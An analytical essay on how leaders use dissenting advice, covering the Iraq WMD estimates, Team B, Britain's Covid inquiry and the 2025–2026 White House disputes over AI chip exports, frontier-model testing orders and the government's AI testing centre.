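The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found that the unclassified version of the estimate replaced the dissents of the State Department, the Energy Department and the Air Force with phrases such as "most analysts believe". The State Department also disputed reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, but the CIA dropped this dissent from a later analysis of Iraq's weapons declaration, according to *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, the Arms Control Association's summary of a Senate committee's inquiry.

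Unlike the edited version, President George W. Bush's one-page summary stated that both departments dissented on the tubes, National Journal (2006) reported. His national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had said on television in September 2002 that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence*, a New York Times investigation, cited unnamed officials who said that her staff had learned of the Energy Department's doubts almost a year earlier. The edited version therefore misled the public and the many members of Congress who did not read the full text, but the president's circle had been told of the main objection.

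The dissenters were also wrong about a good deal. The text in the Australian Parliament's *A Comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* shows that the Energy Department agreed, on other grounds, that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. A president who had followed the Energy Department on every point would still have believed that Saddam was working on a bomb. Neither department disputed the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which proved false.

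Bush appointed a commission led by Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator. In March 2005 it reported that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. Analysts said political pressure had not changed their conclusions, but the commission thought they had worked in an atmosphere that discouraged scepticism. It had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence, so it could not say whether stronger dissent would have stopped the war.

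Britain's inquiry under John Chilcot, which could examine the politicians, reported in 2016 that Tony Blair's government had presented the threat from Iraq's weapons of mass destruction with a certainty the intelligence did not justify. It also found that neither the intelligence committee nor the policymakers had examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had such weapons. An earlier British inquiry had shown how an organisation can leave a dissenter unable to argue his case. Brian Jones, a weapons expert in defence intelligence, objected in writing to the government's public dossier of September 2002. His superiors overruled him partly because of a new secret report that his staff were not allowed to read. The intelligence service later withdrew that report as unreliable.

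After Chilcot, the British defence ministry wrote a handbook that tells officials to invite "reasonable challenge", but there is little public evidence on whether it has changed any decisions. The United States had already put its remedy into law. The intelligence reform act of December 2004 made the new director of national intelligence responsible for alternative analysis, which the act also calls red-team analysis. A red team is a group assigned to attack a plan or assessment to find its faults. A 2007 directive then told analysts to consider alternatives "where appropriate", which leaves the choice to the people whose assumptions are in question.

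Few studies have evaluated this duty, and their evidence is thin. Marchio (2023), in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, counts the CIA's Red Cell, which the agency's director ordered two days after the 11 September 2001 attacks, as a success. Marchio knows the system well, having evaluated intelligence reports for the director of national intelligence, but the article does not compare the accuracy of analysis before and after the law. Marchio also concedes that preconceptions still did harm before the Arab uprisings of 2011 and Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. A 2016 RAND study found that reports using structured methods of this kind considered a wider range of outcomes, but that the agencies did not systematically check whether the methods worked.

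One well-documented use of a red team came before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. CIA analysts were mostly confident that bin Laden was there. A red team from another centre reviewed the same evidence, and one of its members put the chance as low as 40 per cent. Obama decided that the odds were about even and ordered the raid anyway. The red team did not change his decision, but it probably gave him a more realistic idea of the risk.

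### Britain's Covid advice

Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs Britain's Covid inquiry, has published two reports that bear on advice to government. The first, from July 2024, covered planning before 2020, when Britain had prepared mainly for influenza. Hallett found that ministers had not heard a wide enough range of scientific opinion and had not questioned what they heard. She called groupthink a "systemic flaw" that affected officials, experts and ministers, according to Civil Service World. She recommended that the civil service regularly bring in red teams from outside government.

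The report of November 2025 examined the decisions themselves. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) gives its verdict on all four of the United Kingdom's governments as "too little, too late". Dunton's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reports that slow action in early 2020 could have cost more than 20,000 lives. That figure depends on models of what an earlier lockdown would have done, so it is much less certain than the inquiry's findings about who told whom what.

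Hallett also found that a "toxic and chaotic" culture around the prime minister, Boris Johnson, and his chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, had made advice and decisions worse. Markson (2025) reports in *Covid Inquiry* that this culture made it hard for the centre of government to recruit senior leaders. An adviser who expects abuse may keep quiet or work elsewhere, even if nobody threatens to dismiss her.

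Comparing the four governments suggests that this culture was not the main cause of the early delay. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had different leaders and advisers, yet they also failed to grasp the danger in time. But they relied too heavily on London to take the lead, so the four governments did not judge the evidence independently. Johnson's circle may have mattered more later in 2020, when the governments' choices differed more.

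Hearing more disagreement did not always help either. On 20 September 2020, Johnson heard from scientists who opposed another lockdown and others who wanted fast action. The next day, his official scientific advisers recommended a short lockdown. He waited until November, and Hallett thought that acting in late September or early October might have made the second lockdown shorter or unnecessary. Consulting the sceptics was reasonable, because lockdowns did great harm and the experts' first plan had been poor. But a leader who dislikes the main advice can use a wider range of opinion as a reason to wait.

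The government replied to the first report in January 2025 and supported the principle of using red teams. Prime Minister Keir Starmer acknowledged the second report's main criticism in a written statement on the day it was published (Hansard, 2025). Patient Safety Learning's *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025) notes that the second report also recommends openly recruiting experts to the emergency scientific advisory group. That would add members with different knowledge, whereas a red team may only review what the group already knows. No comparable emergency has yet tested either remedy.

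### Team B

American intelligence had missed the 1973 war too, and William Colby, the director of central intelligence, asked his staff to design a permanent devil's advocate. In declassified memos, Marchio found that managers feared a role-player would take ever more extreme positions, and that policymakers would not know what to do with an official argument nobody believed. George Carver, who supervised the senior officers responsible for national estimates, wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong but that it was "rash" to assume they always are. The staff study noted that managers preferred the options least likely to have any real effect. Colby received a compromise proposal in February 1975, and no record shows that he acted on it.

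The president's board of intelligence advisers then pressed for a challenge because it suspected that the agencies were underestimating the Soviet Union. In 1976 Colby's successor, George H. W. Bush, let outside experts write rival assessments from the same secret files. Two of these "B Teams" studied missile accuracy and air defences, and worked fairly smoothly with the government's analysts. The third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, addressed the much broader question of what Soviet leaders wanted.

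Pipes's team concluded that Moscow was seeking superiority and that the agencies had missed this because they assumed Soviet leaders thought like Americans. The criticism had some basis, because the agencies had predicted too few Soviet missiles in the 1960s. The CIA's internal review, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, agreed that analysts put too little effort into understanding Soviet motives, but found that the team's report lacked documentation and called the team's charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic".

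The team's own forecasts were inaccurate. It expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 of its new Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the true number was less than half that. When it found no evidence that Moscow had a new way of detecting submarines without sound, it suggested that such a system might already be in service. By this reasoning, both finding a weapon and failing to find it count as evidence of danger. The CIA later judged that its regular estimates from these years had also exaggerated the pace of Soviet modernisation, so the sceptics had pushed the government further into an error it was already making.

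Authentic dissenters tend to do better than devil's advocates in laboratory experiments, but the team's members sincerely believed what they wrote and were still inaccurate. Paul Warnke, who later ran the US arms control agency, blamed the way the panel was chosen. Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel* quotes his complaint that it consisted entirely of people who had "made careers of viewing the Soviet menace with alarm". The panel's members therefore challenged the agencies without disagreeing among themselves. The Silberman–Robb commission had this case in mind when it recommended contrarian groups that would be "licensed to be troublesome" but would not simply take a harder line.

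Defenders of Team B reply that overestimating an enemy is the safer mistake. Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that one should always use worst-case analysis, and that if the United States had won the Cold War by too much, "so be it". This is a fair argument when precautions are cheap, but Reagan's military build-up cost more than a trillion dollars, and an opponent who sees such a build-up may arm faster in response. Israel has faced the same choice since 2023. Roll writes that it now tends to assume the worst about its neighbours' intentions and so has intervened more in Syria, which could prevent a surprise attack or help create an enemy.

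### What an inquiry can establish

A good inquiry has better evidence than almost any other study of advisers. The Agranat and Hallett inquiries could compare a minister's testimony with the minutes and with the testimony of an official who was in the same meeting. Journalists rarely get both minutes and testimony, and historians usually have to wait decades for them. Inquiries are therefore fairly reliable on whether a warning existed, who received it and what happened to it next.

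Official inquiries are much less reliable on whether dissent would have helped. Governments order them after disasters, so no counterpart to the Agranat report covers the years when devil's advocates predicted a war that never came. Investigators also know which reports turned out to matter, whereas an analyst in the first days of October 1973 had to pick out the lieutenant's documents from many others that fitted an exercise, and Egypt had held similar exercises before. People studied Team B because its dissenters had won influence and their forecasts could be checked against Soviet forces, which makes it a useful corrective to these inquiries.

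The terms of an inquiry can also affect who gets blamed. The Agranat Commission considered only ministers' direct responsibility and mostly blamed officers. The Silberman-Robb Commission could examine the analysts but not the White House. Inquiries with such limits will tend to recommend better advice because that is what they were allowed to study, even if the leader had already heard the objection and gone ahead anyway.

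## White House decisions on frontier AI, 2025 to 2026

Evidence about President Trump's AI advisers comes from journalists, a few public documents and the participants' own statements. No official inquiry has yet questioned the advisers or examined their papers. The available evidence is good enough to reconstruct three decisions in some detail: whether to sell advanced chips to China, how to test frontier models before release, and what to do about Anthropic's models.

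### Advisers in 2025

Trump's first AI advisers in his second term came from venture capital. David Sacks took charge of AI and cryptocurrency policy, and Sriram Krishnan, formerly of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, became a senior policy adviser. Three days after taking office, Trump signed an order revoking much of the Biden administration's AI policy, with Sacks standing beside him. When Trump asked whether the order would put the country at the forefront, Sacks replied, "Absolutely," according to The Information. Fortune (2025) reported that Sacks and Krishnan later produced the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The two largely agreed with each other and with the president that the main danger was losing to China through too much regulation.

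The National Security Council might have offered other views, but it was shrinking. In April 2025, after the activist Laura Loomer brought him a list of names, Trump dismissed officials including David Feith, the council's senior director for technology and national security. In May Trump moved his national security adviser, Mike Waltz, to another post and gave the job to Marco Rubio, who also remained secretary of state. Later that month the White House put more than 100 council staff on leave.

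Officials defended the cuts as a return to the council's original, smaller role. This is reasonable, since departments have their own experts and Henry Kissinger also held both of Rubio's jobs at once in the 1970s. But the national security adviser is supposed to present the departments' disagreements to the president fairly, which is harder for someone who also runs a department.

It is difficult to trace any AI decision to the dismissals. Feith was a well-known supporter of strict controls on technology exports to China, yet the government tightened those controls within two weeks of removing him. It relaxed them three months later.

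### Chips for China

Nvidia had designed the chip, the H20, to be weak enough to comply with earlier export limits. In early April 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club, and NPR reported that the administration had dropped a plan to restrict the chip. Days later the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell H20s to China, which stopped the sales. In July Huang met Trump again, and Nvidia then announced that the government would grant the licences.

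Officials gave different reasons for the reversal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick connected it to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, and said China was getting only America's fourth-best chip. Sacks argued that a ban would leave the Chinese market to Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. Two weeks after Nvidia's announcement, 20 security specialists and former officials, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, objected in a letter to Lutnick that the H20 was very good at running AI models, even if it was poor at training them. There is no public evidence that anyone inside the government made the same technical point to Trump before he decided.

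In August Trump added a condition that Nvidia pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. The payment did not address the fear that the chips would help China's armed forces, because it did not change what the chips could do. It also gave the government a financial interest in selling more of them. But Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, so the policy had little chance to do the good or harm people expected.

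Nvidia then wanted permission to sell China a version of Blackwell, its newest generation of chips, and Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that Rubio, Lutnick and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, advised against it, and Trump did not make the offer. On 8 December he announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, an older chip than Blackwell but far more powerful than the H20, with 25 per cent of the revenue going to the US government. Huang had visited Trump the week before. On the day of the announcement, federal prosecutors publicised a case against people accused of smuggling H200s to China.

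Despite Huang's visits, Trump did not always do what his last visitor wanted. In October, Huang wanted to sell Blackwell chips, and three senior officials stopped him. The H200 decision kept the newest chips at home and let older ones go abroad, so it could be seen as the kind of middle option that nobody worked out for Truman in 1950. But no public paper sets out how much computing power China would gain from H200s or why the H200 was the right place to draw the line, so an outsider can't tell whether the decision was a considered compromise or simply split the difference.

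A year later the dispute was still unresolved, though some of the people in it had changed positions. Chinese firms had been renting time on advanced Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. In November 2026, amid a chip scandal that led to Huang losing his job, the Commerce Department published a rule to stop this. According to *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026), the department stated in the rule that it had written it at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. A former Biden official thought the wording suggested that Commerce had been "dragged kicking and screaming". The same source reports that Trump had earlier told Lutnick to pursue restrictions on Nvidia's chips, but Lutnick had resisted because he feared a trade war.

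If that report is right, Lutnick disagreed with an instruction and was slow to carry it out, which is what critics of disloyal officials complain about. Yet his objection was close to Trump's own view. Hours after the rule appeared, Trump told reporters that he understood "both sides" and would make a decision, although his government had just published one. The council that directed the rule alongside the Treasury clearly kept some influence despite the cuts, but it had not got the president to settle the question before the rule came out.

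### Mythos and the rise of Wiles and Bessent

Sacks left his White House post in late March 2026 but continued to co-chair the president's council of outside science and technology advisers. Around the same time, Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company let only selected organisations use it.

Mythos alarmed Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who worried about banks. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that he thought Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was responding too slowly, and that the two disagreed about whose job it was to respond. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes how Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, listened to Bessent and helped to reopen contact with Anthropic. Relations had been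 bad since earlier in the year, when the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance.

So a single product launch widened the range of views among Trump's advisers. Neither Bessent nor Wiles was an AI specialist or had been appointed to be sceptical about unregulated AI. Trump trusted them for other reasons, which probably made him more willing to listen to their worries than to the same worries from a safety researcher.

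The officials who now wanted action disagreed about what it should be. In May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that future models might go through a process "just like an FDA drug", in which the government would have to approve them before sale. Wiles and Sacks played this down, and Hassett retreated. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* also reports a struggle over whether Commerce or the security agencies should test models. Commerce's testing centre published a page about new agreements with developers, and days later its staff received an unexplained order to take it down.

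### What happened on 21 May

Officials from several departments spent weeks negotiating an executive order on AI, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* (E&E News) reported that companies began to receive details on the night of Tuesday 19 May. The next day, the White House invited the heads of the main developers to a signing on Thursday afternoon.

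Sacks had taken part in reviewing the order that week, and officials believed he would support it. On Wednesday night he began raising objections. On Thursday morning he called Trump "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included", a White House official told Politico (*White House yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*). Sacks feared that a voluntary review would one day become mandatory, slow American companies and help China catch up.

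Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*. The Jakarta Post (2026) reported that Musk denied having killed the order. Semafor reported that industry opponents also worked through staff at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air.

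Trump said publicly that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The Hill's *Trump’s last-minute AI order switch exposes White House divides* (2026) quotes him as saying that it "could've been a blocker". Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* gives another possible explanation, citing a report that several top executives couldn't come and planned to send deputies, which would have spoiled the photographs.

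### The draft and the signed order

Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed an order with the same title, this time in private. Gizmodo published the May draft in full, and the Federal Register published the final text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), so readers can compare the two.

Both documents mostly concern the government's own computer security. The third section, the contested part, directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency to devise a secret test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered". Developers could then choose to give the government access to a covered model before they released it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

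Apart from minor wording, the signed order differs from the draft in two ways. It gives the government up to 30 days with a model, down from up to 90 in the draft. It also tells the agencies to consult the commerce secretary through the director of the standards institute that houses the testing centre, whereas the draft told them to consult the director. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies the same two changes and adds that some companies had wanted the window cut to 14 days.

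The shorter window would reduce the number of models the government has to review at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein mention a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. If all six had been covered models and each had been under review for the full 90 days, the government would have had about six to test at any time, compared with about two under a 30-day window. A small testing staff might do better work on two models than on six, but it would also have a third of the time to find a flaw that takes weeks to appear. In both texts the window ends when the trusted partners get the model, not at public release as many news reports said, so the public could wait longer.

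Sacks's main objection, that the scheme could turn into a licensing system, did not change the text. The draft already stated that nothing in the section authorised compulsory licensing or approval, and the signed order repeats that sentence word for word. Yet *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (NewsBusters, 2026) reports that on 2 June he praised the order for expressly forbidding a licensing system. Either he had not taken in that sentence in May, or he mainly wanted the shorter window, or he accepted that he had lost and praised the order anyway.

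Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance who works for BGR, took the last view, saying that Sacks had perhaps won the battle over timing but "lost the war". *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) also calls the two versions nearly identical. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order did almost nothing to protect Americans, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, feared that officials would use it to extend their control over AI.

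### Private access or useful dissent

Critics of the cancellation argue that private access to the president overrode weeks of staff work. Frazier and Rozenshtein complain that AI policy now depends on "whomever the president happened to talk to last". The sequence of events supports them. Sacks had been present when he could have objected and others could have answered, but he reportedly gave the impression that he was content. He then made his case to Trump privately, when nobody could reply. No published account describes Trump asking Bessent or Cairncross for a response before he cancelled the ceremony.

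A defender of Trump could argue that he was right to listen to Sacks that morning. The staff had agreed on a text and the guests were on their way when Sacks, who knew the industry well, told the president that the plan had a flaw. Most writers on groupthink would want a leader to listen to such an objection, just as they would have wanted Schlesinger to speak up before the Bay of Pigs. Sacks's points were also reasonable. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who wanted the order, concede that 90 days is a real disadvantage in a fast race, that the testers might not cope, and that voluntary schemes can become templates for compulsory ones.

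The weak point in this defence is the idea that Sacks was challenging a consensus. The departments had been fighting over the order for weeks, and a source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that Sacks hated the order too. Sacks disagreed with the staff but agreed with the president, so by Calvert's reasoning Trump could learn little from the objection alone.

However, the order came back almost intact within two weeks, which counts against the critics. If people with access to Trump had simply overridden his staff's work, the order should have been dropped or lost most of its content. Nobody has explained in public what changed Trump's mind, but a group that reportedly included Bessent still wanted the order signed, and more than 60 conservative figures, including Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, had urged him to go further and make testing compulsory. The administration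 says Trump postponed the order because he thought the text too burdensome and signed it once the burden was lighter, and the documents are consistent with that account.

The process on 21 May was poor by the standard in Trump's own memorandum on the National Security Council, which calls for staff to report disagreements accurately to the president. It looks more ordinary over the full fortnight. Lewis Strauss also bypassed his colleagues after losing an argument in 1949, but he did it in a signed letter, and Truman had two months to hear their response. A phone call three hours before a ceremony leaves a president able only to sign or cancel. If Sacks had objected on Tuesday, the staff could have cut the window to 30 days and kept the date.

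### The money behind the advice

All the callers had business interests in the result. Musk and Zuckerberg were both building frontier models, and a pre-release review might have delayed them. The New York Times had reported in November 2025 that Sacks still held stakes in hundreds of technology companies, at least 449 of them with some connection to AI. Sacks denied any conflict, and the White House had given him ethics waivers on the grounds that he had sold or was selling his most significant holdings. No evidence has emerged that he called Trump to protect an investment, and he had argued against AI regulation for years.

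The companies on the other side also had interests. According to Kahn, Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the voluntary scheme. Techdirt quotes reporting that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared tighter rules would help Anthropic and OpenAI keep their lead. Several of these four companies make models that anyone may download, or sell hardware to people who use such models, and strict rules could hurt that business.

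Dewatripont and Tirole's model shows that advocates with a stake in a decision can still serve a leader well if he hears from both sides and can judge their evidence. All the reported callers in the last hours before the ceremony were from one side.

### Export controls on Anthropic

In its order of 2 June, the White House avoided anything that looked like a licence. In the second week of June, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls on it, and the dispute ended with the company taking down its Mythos and Fable models. Axios described the result as effectively a licensing regime that could eventually extend to other developers.

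This did not legally contradict the order, because the sentence disclaiming licensing covers only its own section and the Commerce Department's power over exports comes from other laws. But Sacks had feared that a voluntary review would gradually become compulsory, and the government reached something close to compulsion in about ten days by using export powers that his phone call had not affected.

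Axios gives a partial account of whose views were heard. Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Bessent, who doesn't oversee AI testing. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so it stood to lose money if they became unavailable. That may make its warning more credible, though Amazon also develops models of its own. Cairncross, whose office was supposed to coordinate cyber policy, thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent's allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Cairncross's head of policy and Krishnan were both about to leave. Axios names nobody who put Anthropic's case to the president before the letter was sent.

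Outsiders cannot yet judge whether the decision was right, because the safety problem that Amazon reported has not been described in enough detail. If the danger was serious, Bessent's informal network did what an emergency requires by getting a company's warning to the cabinet quickly. One senior official praised Lutnick for "fixing a problem". If the danger was not serious, the government forced two of the world's most capable models off the market based on one company's claim.

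The developer's identity may have mattered. According to Kahn, the White House had earlier stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, but had not applied the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable in tests by OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had publicly expressed his dislike of Anthropic. But Bessent and Wiles had been repairing relations with the company, so hostility can't be the whole explanation.

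The controls interrupted Anthropic's business only briefly. At the G7 summit in mid-June, Lutnick was already leading talks on wider access to advanced models, while Chris Fall, the head of the Commerce testing centre, held technical meetings in Washington. In November Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos.

The episode also makes it harder to argue that Trump's advisers kept him from regulating AI. Within three weeks, he cancelled a voluntary scheme as too burdensome and let his commerce secretary impose a compulsory one. His general dislike of regulation did not change, but the two decisions differed in who brought him the problem and whether it was presented as a general policy or as a specific danger from one company.

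### The task force and the November departures

Senior officials met almost daily over the summer to discuss possible safeguards, according to *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (Hindustan Times, 2026). They completed the voluntary review scheme but had not published it by early September. At that time, *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reported new quarrels, with Commerce and the White House science office, under Michael Kratsios, competing for control of AI policy. The two had split a summit in North Carolina, with Kratsios leading the first day and Lutnick the second. A White House spokesperson called the story "fake news", and Kratsios told reporters, "We're one team."

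At the start of October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of AI policy and of a "super intelligence" task force. Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist who runs the federal personnel office, became co-chair. Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026) describes Bessent and Wiles as favoring some oversight, and Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael as wary of it. By then Commerce had used the voluntary review on leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Kupor said it was "totally fine" that people held different views, but that there was "no daylight" between the president and anyone else on the need to win.

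Wiles stayed only another month. Republicans lost control of Congress in the midterm elections on 3 November. *Trump replaces chief of staff Susie Wiles with Stephen Miller* (Pantazi, Caputo and Walker, 2026) reports that Trump blamed her and that she resigned two days later. It describes an adviser who disagreed only in private and was often the last person Trump consulted before a big decision. She had opposed the war with Iran and the harshest immigration tactics, which, according to the article, were the main causes of the defeat. Malis would count her as loyal. Her loyalty kept her influential for almost two years, but she did not stop the decisions she opposed, and she was blamed when they went badly.

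Her departure had little to do with AI, but it may have affected AI policy more than most decisions about AI did. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* calls her the "undisputed AI wrangler" of the previous eight months, who had coordinated the departments. Stephen Miller, a champion of Trump's most hardline policies, replaced her on 9 November. His views on testing frontier models are much less well known than his views on immigration, so it is too early to assume that sceptics of regulation gained an ally.

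Ten days later Cairncross left office too. Isenstadt and Curi (2026) first reported his departure in *Scoop*, describing it as a resignation timed to let the Senate confirm a successor before Democrats took control in January. Two officials told them that Miller had pushed him out, and one said that he lacked the credentials for the job. Two other sources called the departure amicable. According to Inquisitr's *Sean Cairncross exits cyber director role* (2026), another official told The Hill that the White House had let him go. If the officials' account is right, a chief of staff known for loyalty to Trump removed someone for incompetence. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, was to take over, but on 23 November DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* that Clayton would run the office while she sought confirmation.

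These contradictions are a reason to be cautious about the rest of the evidence. People in the same building, speaking within hours of each other, disagreed about whether a man had resigned. There are also fewer sources than headlines. Only one White House official said that Sacks called Trump without telling even his own staff, and most later accounts repeat Politico's report. That official may have been one of the people Sacks had embarrassed. More people described Bessent's impatience with Cairncross, but several of them could be Bessent's allies. Even Wiles's role is uncertain. The Information reported that she ran day-to-day AI policy for several months, but in June, in the middle of that period, Axios wrote that she was not usually involved in it.

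The texts of the orders, the dates and Trump's public remarks are much better established, and the comparison between the May and June orders depends only on these.

### Many sides and no referee

Wired has reported "ten sides" to the administration's argument over AI. Bessent wanted oversight of models and tight limits on chips. Lutnick's department tested models but resisted limits on chips. Sacks opposed new regulation and favoured chip sales. The science office, the cyber director, the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon each had their own claims, and Bannon's allies wanted compulsory tests. A president whose advisers already disagree this much doesn't need to assign someone to argue the opposing case.

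This variety helped to some extent. Bessent's alarm put Mythos on the agenda of a White House that had wanted to leave AI alone, and Sacks's objection may have produced a more workable review period. But the divided groups that did well in the Munich experiments worked together until they agreed on an answer, whereas Trump's advisers often made their cases separately, and disputes he had apparently settled resumed. He reopened the testing order on the morning of the ceremony and the chip rule on the day it appeared.

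Some of this may be deliberate. Franklin Roosevelt gave rival subordinates overlapping jobs so that they would bring their disputes to him, and a president about to negotiate with Xi has good reason not to commit himself on chips. But people who have to act on the decision, such as developers preparing a release or allies preparing their own tests, can't plan around a policy that may change with the next call.

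Multiple advocacy, Alexander George's design for using opposed advisers, depends on a neutral manager who makes sure each side hears and answers the other. Wiles seems to have come closest to doing that job for AI. By early December 2026 the job had fallen largely to Clayton, who was running the intelligence agencies, AI policy and the cyber office. His task force was about halfway through its 120 days, and its recommendations were due around the end of January 2027.

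## Government AI testers and their access to leaders

When Trump's advisers argued over Mythos in 2026, they could not measure the model's abilities themselves, so they had to rely on its developer, other companies such as Amazon, or government testers. Testers are rarely present when a leader decides, but they supply facts that the advisers argue over. Their independence therefore affects which bad news reaches the advisers.

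Suppose that one new model in five is dangerous, and that a test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones. If the testers report everything, a clean result lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20 per cent to about 3 per cent. Suppose an official who dislikes bad news then changes half of the warnings to clean results before they reach the leader. A model reported as clean now has a 13 per cent chance of being dangerous, but a leader who doesn't know about the changes still believes the chance is 3 per cent.

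### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Robertson's *US removes ‘safety’ from AI Safety Institute*, the change moved its focus away from safety in general. The centre was to concentrate on national security threats, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and help defend American companies against foreign regulation.

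An office that promotes an industry has some reason to go easy on it. But the new name alone is weak evidence of a problem, because Britain had dropped "safety" from its institute's name four months earlier, and both the British institute and the American centre kept testing models after they were renamed.

It was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after Trump ordered the government on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

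Changes of director probably mattered more than changes of name. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over the centre. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Someone from Anthropic might not judge its models and those of its rivals impartially, but a ban on anyone who has worked for a leading developer would exclude many people who know how to test these systems. For example, the centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to work at OpenAI.

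### Testing Anthropic's models

Chris Fall replaced Burns and was running the office when the government imposed export controls on Anthropic in June. The office seems to have tested the company's model days before it went offline, but Transformer concludes that the results had little influence on the decision. Fall was not among the seven officials Politico named as having weighed in on the White House's first response.

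The testers had more influence on how the dispute ended. According to WIRED, the centre's staff met Anthropic's technical teams for weeks to work out stronger protections against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic's Fable 5 model came back online once the new protections were judged strong enough. Bessent and Wiles had also been pressing the Commerce Department to help restore access, so technical evidence was not the only influence.

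Fall resigned on 20 July, three months after his appointment. A Commerce official told Isenstadt and Curi that the job had always been temporary and that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, had spent several weeks reviewing candidates to replace Fall. The department gave Rozen, a Reuters reporter, no reason for the departure. In a letter to Lutnick, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote that public reporting indicated the White House had ousted Fall, and he asked for the justification (Khanna, 2026). But the Axios story cited in the letter describes a resignation, so the evidence for a dismissal is weak.

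Raman became acting director while continuing to run NIST. The department said it expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but had not done so by early November.

### The halt to public reports

In June officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while departments carried out Trump's new testing order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A short pause could be sensible, because the order's cyberattack test is secret and a careless report might reveal what the government was testing for or describe a flaw before the developer had fixed it.

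Members of both parties objected. The Republican senator Ted Budd asked officials to let the centre resume publishing (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In an August letter, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked for an unclassified explanation of how the administration judges frontier models and limits access to them.

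The centre continued to publish some work after the halt began, although some news reports gave the impression that it had stopped altogether. NIST's list of the centre's publications from that period includes assessments of three Chinese models. In November the centre published draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra ability that an AI system gives its users, and invited comments until February 2027 (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)).

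The centre has published no new assessment of an American model, even though it had reviewed several by October. One innocent explanation is that American developers hand over unreleased models in confidence, whereas anyone can download the Chinese models in question. But confidentiality doesn't rule out publication, since the centre's predecessor and Britain published joint tests of American models in 2024, before or around the models' release.

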